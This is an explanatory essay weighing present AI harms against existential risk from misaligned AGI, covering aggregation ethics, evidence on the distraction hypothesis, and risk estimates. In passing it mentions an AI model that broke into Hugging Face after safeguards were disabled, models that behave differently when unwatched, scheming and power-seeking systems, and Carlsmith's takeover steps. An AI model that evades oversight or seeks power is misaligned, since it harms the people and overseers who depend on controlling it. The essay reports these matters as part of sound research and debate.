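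Talk of extinction can make the problems of people already harmed by AI look trivial. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) makes this complaint about misinformation and threats to privacy, which it calls "hardly inconsequential" even though they fall short of annihilation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* calls a focus on imagined long-term risks "a disservice" to the people AI affects today.

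An injured person can also demand a remedy. In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012), Hare gives examples of wrong acts that also wrong a particular person, such as ignoring that person's SOS. Police who jail a man because of a false facial recognition match wrong him, and he can ask for his release, compensation and a change in how they use the software. When a government leaves a small risk in place and no harm results, it is harder to name anyone it has wronged.

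Philosophers draw a related distinction between identified and statistical victims. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels, 2012) gives Jessica McClure as an example of an identified victim. She was a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987, and her family received $700,000 in donations. A statistical victim is someone like the driver who, based on traffic records, will have a serious accident tomorrow. People will often give more to save one identified victim than to save several statistical ones.

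This difference does not fully match the one between present harms and AGI. Many victims of misinformation are statistical. If a false story persuades some readers to refuse a vaccine and a few of them die, nobody may ever know which deaths the story caused. If a misaligned AGI killed everyone within ten years, its victims would include nearly everybody now alive. Those people are identifiable today, though whether the event will happen is uncertain.

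### Whether small risks add up

Helping a few people in serious need, though, can mean leaving many others at a small risk. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. In a country of 100 million people, the research would lower the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million, saving 50 lives on average.

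Anyone who maximizes expected lives saved will fund the research. Curran objects to adding up different people's interests in this way, which philosophers call aggregation. In a second example, a bystander sees an unconscious man lying on the track in front of a driverless train. She can stop the train, but that will make all its passengers very late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. One explanation is that their delays do not add up to anything that could outweigh his death, because no one experiences the total. On this view, Arthur should compare people's claims one at a time, and each patient's claim is vastly stronger than any citizen's.

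The table shows Arthur's two options and a third case, not from Curran, in which a large programme cuts the risk that AI will kill everyone from Hubinger's 10 percent to 9 percent.

| Who would benefit | Cut in each person's chance of dying | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten patients | nearly 100 percentage points | about 10 |
| 100 million citizens | 0.00005 percentage points | 50 |
| Eight billion people | 1 percentage point | 80 million |

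Few people refuse to add up claims altogether. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, observes that many would save a large enough number of people from paralysis rather than save one person from death, but would not let that person die to prevent migraines, no matter how many. Many philosophers therefore accept partial aggregation, the view that weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one only if each is strong enough compared with it.

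The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that five million headaches are worse than one death. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) examines his argument, which first compares one death with five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The risk is worse, because it would kill five of them on average. People readily run such a risk to get rid of a headache, for example by driving to a chemist, so five million headaches must be worse still. *Quantifying Harm* finds a weakness in the stories that make these steps persuasive, because people tend to treat a tiny risk as zero when they think of an everyday activity and to exaggerate it when they imagine poisonous gas threatening a city.

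Another reply, in a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, accepts that small benefits cannot outweigh large ones but points out that some benefits to statistical people are large. Curran gives an example with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease, and a dose each would protect them all. Bernard's claim is five times as strong as anyone else's if claims are judged by each person's prospects. But one of the five will die without the medicine, and that person's claim is as strong as Bernard's if claims are judged by what will happen.

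The same reply would support AI security research if each citizen faced a separate risk. Arthur's donation would then save about 50 of them, though nobody could say which 50. But the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, and his donation would have only a one in two million chance of making a difference. Curran therefore discounts the claims of those who would die to reflect how little his donation changes their chance of dying, and the claims remain weak however they are assessed.

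This is a serious objection to spending money on people in the far future, whose prospects nobody can change by much. It applies less clearly to people now alive. In the table's third case, each person gains 20,000 times as much as one of Arthur's citizens. Partial aggregation does not specify precisely whether that is enough to compete with a patient's near-certain death. If the programme consisted of a million small grants, each grant would do so little for any one person that a funder might reject them all while approving of the programme as a whole. Horton argues that partial aggregation has unacceptable implications when people face risks and make several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk, and blames the principles that Horton uses to connect one decision to the next.

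The objection also weakens the case for working on misinformation. If a false video misleads ten million people slightly, each of them has a weak claim, and these claims don't add up any more than the passengers' delays do. Someone who rejects aggregation therefore has good reason to help a wrongly jailed man before funding AI security research or most work on misinformation.

Müller and Spielkamp hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and that calculations of expected value leave this out. But people who fear AGI can appeal to rights as well. If AI companies are "gambling with our lives", as Jacob Coxon put it, they are imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it, which would wrong people alive today even if future generations had no moral weight.

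### Remedies that already exist

People also know more about how to fix present harms. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) finds that the problems organizations create when they deploy AI are not fundamentally different from older ones, and that established methods and regulation could address them. For example, a law could require lenders and employers to disclose when they use AI to make decisions about mortgages or jobs. CCS Insight's *Talk of AI Dangers Overlooks Current Harms* (2023) suggests that such a rule would give people a way to appeal.

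Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch is developing ways to assess how an AI system will affect people's fundamental rights. It also tested safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and found that they failed to recognize and protect regional candidates. A company can correct a fault like that once someone points it out. By contrast, Evan Hubinger says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and Marcus complains that no safety work funded by people worried about extinction has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. On this view, additional money should go to problems that people already know how to address.

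However, a remedy that is available in theory may not be politically feasible. *AI Narrative Breakdown* adds the condition "if there were the political will", and with enough political will governments could restrict the development of AGI too. Some present harms are also harder to address than others. CCS Insight warns that there are few ways to regulate AI-made propaganda and disinformation, particularly when the user is a hostile foreign government. The argument is therefore stronger for biased lending than for misinformation.

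The lack of a solution can also be a reason to look for one. Early research may be useful and require few resources because so little is known, and if the work takes decades, it has to start before anyone can promise results.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

The *Nature* editorial of June 2023, as Price quotes it, called talk of an AI doomsday "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from real issues. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Hanna and Bender object that the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden that summer are toothless and hint at theoretical dangers instead of real ones.

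Some critics think companies use the fear of extinction to avoid regulation, while others think they use it to obtain rules that hurt their rivals. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* notes that many prominent people who want AI regulated have ties to established companies, whose products rivals can copy. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures could protect those companies by shutting out smaller developers, depending on how governments design the rules. Both groups of critics could be right if companies prefer rules about future systems to rules about the products they sell now. Müller and Spielkamp describe a motive for that preference. Attention to extinction does a company little financial harm, because either AI remains controllable and the profits continue, or everyone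 dies and profits no longer matter.

Dramatic language can also hide who was responsible for an accident. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball objects to reports that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In this account, the break-in was a failure of OpenAI's security.

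Exaggerating what AI can do can also cause direct harm. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, argues that such exaggeration has encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before the technology is ready.

None of this shows that the warnings are false. A locksmith has an interest in telling people about burglaries, but police burglary figures do not depend on the locksmith's motives. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* therefore recommends judging the argument on its merits. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an early reply to the editorial, advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

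When insiders give a probability that outsiders cannot check, their word is most of the evidence, so their motives are relevant and it is reasonable to ask what they gain by giving it. But the answer does not always count against them. Coxon gave up his job, and Anthropic's head of alignment science did not make the company look good by admitting that it lacks a plan. Ball accepts that most or many of those who give such warnings are sincere, as do Richards and colleagues.

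Companies can also gain from the opposite message. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the *Noema* essay with three others, is a vice president at Google, and the essay argues against putting AI research under controls like those on nuclear weapons. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor but says donations do not influence its authors' conclusions. These connections do not show that either piece is wrong, and the same standard should apply to people who warn of extinction.

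### Denying the risk and objecting to its share of attention

Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views on X by 9 September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The people who replied that present harms deserved more attention disagreed with him about different things.

Bender's scepticism goes deepest because she doubts the technology itself. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her view that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". In 2023 she and Hanna compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that chatbots could reason. That denial is hard to maintain now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the harms on their list, such as wrongful arrests, are just as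 bad even if AI can reason.

Gary Marcus rejects predictions that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, but he expects machines to become superintelligent eventually. He complains that nobody has explained carefully how a superintelligence with a motive to take over would manage to kill every human being. This is a fair challenge to predictions of extinction, though a permanent loss of control that left people alive would also be an existential catastrophe. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus describes himself as "fully with the doomers in wanting to prepare for the future", provided that people start from a realistic view of the present. Better evidence that a takeover was possible soon could therefore change his priorities. In October he warned on Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation was not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert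 Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

Philip Ball directs much of his criticism at journalists. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI break-in, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had. Ball wants urgent laws on fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He also says that Hubinger's 10 percent seems to have no basis. A figure with no basis could be too low or too high, so rejecting it does not show that the risk is small.

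Ethan Mollick takes the apocalypse seriously, and his argument doesn't depend on any of these doubts. He told Mills that he was also worried about "1,000 other things" that were "already going to happen". He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and people to discuss how a technology that is damaging schools might also become a universal tutor. Several of these concerns are about the next few years, so the argument from documented harm only partly supports his position. He is mostly comparing a probable near future with a less certain catastrophe.

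Richards and colleagues share Mollick's complaint about attention. They argue that attention is finite, and that a focus on existential risk can impair work on known harms while the reverse is not true. But if attention is finite, the competition should run both ways, since a regulator who spends an hour on biased hiring can't spend it on AGI. In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, concern about existential risk did not crowd out concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' agendas.

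## The view that the two concerns do not compete, and the evidence on distraction

Some people think a society can reduce the risk from misaligned AGI and the harm from misinformation at the same time, often with the same measures, because the two problems have causes in common. They also deny that worrying about extinction keeps people from dealing with present harms, a question on which researchers have gathered evidence since 2023.

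### Common causes and remedies

The field of AI ethics deals with immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, while AI safety deals largely with less certain ones, such as systems with superhuman abilities. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) calls it a mistake to see these problems as disconnected. Research and policy choices made now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so anyone who fears superintelligence has a reason to care how governments handle today's systems. Researchers who study present harms could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who look further ahead.

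The effect of early decisions is easiest to see in regulation. A government worried about deepfakes might set up an agency to inspect AI systems. If far more capable systems appeared ten years later, the agency would already have legal powers, staff and experience. A government that had let companies inspect themselves would have to build all this in a hurry. But an early decision can also be a handicap, since an agency of deepfake experts might be slow to recognize a different kind of danger.

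Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argue that short-term and long-term risks are mostly complementary reasons to regulate AI. They say that both call for oversight at every stage, from design and training to deployment and later adjustment, and that many steps against present harms are also first steps towards regulating more advanced AI. In their view, advocates of regulation also need to unite, because governments are unlikely to act while those advocates disagree about why AI is dangerous.

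The labels "near-term" and "long-term" may make the gap look wider than it is. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, argues that people use the labels inconsistently and that the labels do not capture researchers' real differences over priorities. This objection has become stronger, since Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger fear a catastrophe within about ten years, while disinformation might take longer than that to bring down a democracy. They disagree with critics such as Hanna and Bender mainly about whether the catastrophe is likely at all, and much less about when it would happen.

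Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, borrow a method from corporate risk management. They imagine a chemical company where one executive is worried about spills and another thinks that a business with such high carbon emissions has no long-term future. A well-run company would act on both warnings, working to prevent spills while preparing to change its business. Its effort on each risk should be proportionate to that risk, and its responses should fit together. It can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

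Sætra and Danaher place AI risks on a chart of likelihood and impact. They rate human extinction from runaway AI as unlikely with a very high impact, and discrimination as extremely likely with a lower impact, but stress that these placements are only illustrations. Such a chart would at least let people argue about where a risk belongs without questioning each other's motives. However, someone who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent estimate and someone who thinks the risk is negligible could both follow the rule of proportionate effort and still devote very different amounts of effort to it. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to reject the exercise because those critics see choosing which risks to chart as political. Emily Bender, for example, has said that people who warn of extinction are not "natural allies" of those concerned with real, short-term risks.

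People can cooperate without settling any of this. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two camps use what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible examples. A campaigner against biased hiring and a researcher who fears AGI might both vote for compulsory audits without either adopting the other's view.

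Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, searched for problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers already study. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, and classified the risks and remedies in each. Both fields try to explain why a system behaves as it does, to prevent malicious use and to work out who should govern AI. Researchers in both fields also question what tests of AI systems measure, and both would benefit from finding out. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, lack a clear definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a word like "not".

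Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several other subjects for joint work, including independent audits and the race between developers. Papers that engage with the other field largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly about whether companies and states could credibly promise to cooperate. Another subject is the interaction of many AI systems, which may be safe individually but share a weakness and fail together. Only six of the papers that engage with the other field discuss this.

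### Why a budget still has to be divided

A remedy that helps with both dangers can still require choices between them. Suppose a law gives auditors 40 days of access to a new model before its release. They would have to divide that time between testing whether the model writes persuasive lies about an election and testing whether it behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched.

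The auditors should probably do some of each. If the first few days of any test reveal the most, splitting the 40 days between the dangers will achieve more than spending them all on one, even if that one is much greater. This is a good argument for working on several risks at once, but it does not settle whether to split the time 20 and 20 or 35 and 5. To decide that, the auditors would need to estimate how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much another day of testing would reduce it, which are the questions people disagreed about to begin with.

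Some remedies also work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalized groups. They describe a similar conflict over releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Publishing the weights makes people less dependent on a few companies but also makes the model available to anyone who wants to misuse it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside conflicts in which one field can gain only at the other's expense, and they do not study funding, so their account of common ground leaves out the areas where competition is most likely.

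Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that scarce attention would be a problem for their approach. If scientists, regulators and the public have only so much of it, someone could conclude that it is right to suppress talk of extinction. They hope both sides would discuss whether attention is that scarce, and evidence could help settle this.

### The distraction hypothesis, premise by premise

The distraction hypothesis holds that concern about existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Critics have usually stated it in editorials and interviews, without setting out the steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs it as an argument with two premises:

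1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow, rising nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because its success would have both attracted investors and alarmed people. They also point out that investment could pay for work on present harms. Their explanation for the growth is plausible, but ChatGPT could be the main cause and talk of all-powerful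 machines a smaller one, as Gary Marcus believes. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Swoboda and colleagues attribute AI executives' prominence in policy debates mainly to the power and money they already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that AI companies steer debate towards the future. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images in February 2024, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. OpenAI employees complained to a regulator that year that the company's contracts stopped staff from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to discuss future dangers would be unlikely to use such contracts, though two anecdotes are weak evidence about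 a whole industry.

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on legislation now looks dated. They pointed to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a law on the most advanced AI models. New York's governor signed another the same year. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite both laws as signs that politicians have shifted attention from harms that affect the public now to catastrophic risks.

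The two laws show that legislators have begun to act on catastrophic risk. To show distraction, someone would also have to find laws on present harms that legislators dropped, weakened or never wrote as a result. California's deepfake laws do not rule out distraction, since the state might have passed more of them if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because the total attention and resources available are not always fixed. Thinking about a danger to everyone may even lead people to consider many ways in which AI could go wrong. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms without reducing existential risk. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of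 Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

One weakness of the reconstruction is that it ties four effects together, although a critic could give up the claim about investment and keep the one about legislation. Distraction could also happen in ways the argument omits, for example if young researchers chose to study AGI instead of misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues mostly show that critics have not proved their case, rather than that distraction is not happening.

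### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not change them to fit the results. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

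In each study, three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect people's answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated only capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in a single answer, so in Studies 2 and 3 participants also rated likelihood (how probable the outcome was within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened).

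On a five-point scale, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of immediate risks.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
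| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The three studies tested 69 hypotheses, so a few would probably have passed that threshold by luck, and the adjusted values allow for this. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is significant after adjustment. Reading about extinction may have made people slightly more concerned about present harms, or it may have made no difference.

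The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is some evidence against that reading. It is the largest change in the table, and its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold. If the fall is real, people who had just read about the end of humanity thought bias and misinformation would matter less, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. In the same study, the headlines may have made immediate risks seem more likely, though the evidence for that is weaker.

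The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change in impact, which includes a small fall but excludes one of 0.42. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and all those in Study 3 were American, so a real effect among British readers could have gone undetected. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. That fairly describes the results and is more cautious than the paper's title, which rules distraction out.

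Participants in Study 3 rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, but rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass unemployment a nine can rate extinction only one point higher. The question was also about how "significant" the impact would be, with no mention of deaths or whether people could recover. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to which harm people think would be worse in the worst case.

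### What the experiments cannot show

A participant can give ten points to every risk on the list, but a regulator that hires another expert on AGI has less money for experts on misinformation. People could therefore become more worried about all the risks while work on present harms lost staff and funding. A ranking would be closer to a budget, because one item can rise only if another falls. Studies 1 and 2 collected some rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi base their published test of distraction on the ratings.

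The questions also reminded participants about present harms. Someone who reads five news articles about extinction gets no such reminder and may not think about wrongful arrests that day. An editor who prints those articles may have no room for one about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so their experiments could not show what newspapers leave out when they cover extinction, or what a legislature leaves off its agenda.

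Finally, the participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. Years of such coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. The control group had also lived through the wave of warnings in 2023. If those warnings had already distracted people, they would have done so in every group, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once accepted the distraction argument, said the study was a good opportunity to admit he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the experiments measured, from the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He thought the coalitions had not been distracted either, and that campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts while mostly refusing to work together.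 This is an informed judgement, but the experiments did not test it.

### Policy, searches and grants

Much of the evidence about institutions that Swoboda and colleagues cite comes from an analysis of policy, Google searches and funding in 2023. The statement on extinction appeared that year, so it was a good time to look for a sudden change. Biden's executive order, signed five months after the statement, gave present harms a good deal of space. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk. The organizers justified this by saying that countries could deal with misinformation and bias through their own laws and existing international bodies.

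Google searches for leading critics and for organizations that work on present harms mostly held steady or increased. In a statistical model of the searches, interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, an organization that campaigns against biased AI. There was no clear effect for most other topics. This is weak evidence, because news about AI could have driven all these searches at once.

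Funding for work on present harms did not collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, and in August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million for three years. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so money that arrived in the autumn may reflect decisions made before the statement.

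All these figures are also limited because ChatGPT had made AI a major public issue, so almost anything connected with AI was likely to attract more money and interest. Organizations that work on present harms could have grown and still received less than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. The figures make a sudden loss of support in 2023 unlikely, but they don't rule out slower growth, and they don't cover the three years since. In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still list the influence of funding as an open question.

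### Two research fields

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent in networks with the same structure but randomly shuffled field labels.

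Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration would exist in any network of this shape. The division between the fields is also less complete than it sounds, since 51 percent of the authors in the network had used terms from both, according to Roytburg and Miller's keyword-based classification.

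Co-authorship data show who works together, but not whether one field draws money or attention from the other. If few people move between the fields, then probably few established ethics researchers are leaving for safety research. But the network would not show how many students chose safety over ethics at the start of their careers.

Most AI ethics and AI safety papers ignore the dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without really combining them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's approach, though only about 1.5 percent of ethics papers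 did. The scores involve considerable judgement, and a technical paper on privacy may have no reason to discuss AGI. Still, open hostility is much rarer in research papers than in newspapers.

Silva and Oduro come closer to testing the distraction hypothesis, because they measured how much research each field produced. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They argue that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and neglects harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only 11 percent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

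The researchers' definitions exaggerate the contrast. They acknowledge that they usually counted research on social bias as ethics, and they did not count catastrophic risk alone as a harm to people. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore fall outside the 11 percent. But they also found problems that their definitions cannot explain. Several papers report that filters for toxic language and hate speech work badly for speakers of African American English, which the researchers treated as an ethical problem even though such filters are a safety measure. Most of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish set no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. If companies build tests mainly for the risks in their frameworks, present harms could get less attention inside those companies even if public opinion does not change.

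The growth figures give less support to the distraction hypothesis. Safety rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. But ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout, while the conferences almost tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213. The two fields together went from about 5 percent of all papers to about 12 percent. Safety's added share therefore came mainly from other AI research, such as work on making systems more efficient. These figures cannot rule out that ethics would have grown even faster without the growth in safety.

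Little of this research was about misinformation or catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro counted 187 papers mainly about misinformation and public discourse, but only 28 on scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or controlling AI systems that may resist control. The 28 exclude 113 papers on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and everything safety researchers publish only as preprints or company reports. Even so, about nine in ten papers at these conferences were about neither safety nor ethics.

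## How likely a catastrophe from misaligned AGI is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The probability that misaligned AGI will cause a catastrophe partly determines how much money and research the problem deserves. There are no past cases to count, so some people break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, some survey AI researchers, and some run tournaments in which forecasters argue with each other and revise their answers. The estimates range from less than 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, partly because people were answering different questions.

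### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10 percent over the next hundred years. He thought there was roughly a 50 percent chance that people would build AI more intelligent than themselves in that time, and a 20 percent chance that humanity would lose control of its future if they did. Multiplying the two gives 10 percent. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that Ord's probabilities are very approximate.

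Ord's 20 percent covers everything that might happen after someone builds such a system. In 2021 Carlsmith divided the problem more finely, giving each of his six premises a probability for the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
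| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity loses all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Small changes to the probabilities of the steps make a large difference to their product. If every figure in the table were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 1.6 percent. If every figure were ten points higher, with the last one capped at 100 percent, it would be almost 13 percent. Hardly anyone can tell whether the chance that alignment is very hard is 30, 40 or 50 percent, so an estimate built this way could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

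A long chain of steps can also make a catastrophe look less likely than it is, because some routes to it may skip a step. For instance, a careless company might release a misaligned system even if an aligned one would have been just as easy to build. Still, the method helps someone who puts the total probability at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent compare their estimates for each step and find where they disagree.

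### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the most widely quoted survey in October 2023, questioning 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three questions about extinction. Each participant saw only one of the three, chosen at random.

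| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Only the second question is mainly about misalignment. Someone answering the first or third could also have been thinking of a war fought with AI weapons or a virus that terrorists designed with AI. None of the three separates extinction from a permanent loss of power that leaves people alive.

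The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The middle 90 percent of answers to the first question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Grey and Segerie report a mean of 14.4 percent for the next hundred years, but someone who wanted a less alarming number could accurately report the median for the same question, which was 5 percent.

The answers are also inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI systems cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave higher probabilities on average. The two means are about 2.7 standard errors apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

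In another question, almost all participants were asked to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was only 9 percent, even though participants were now assuming that such machines would exist. Having to split the total five ways may have lowered the figure.

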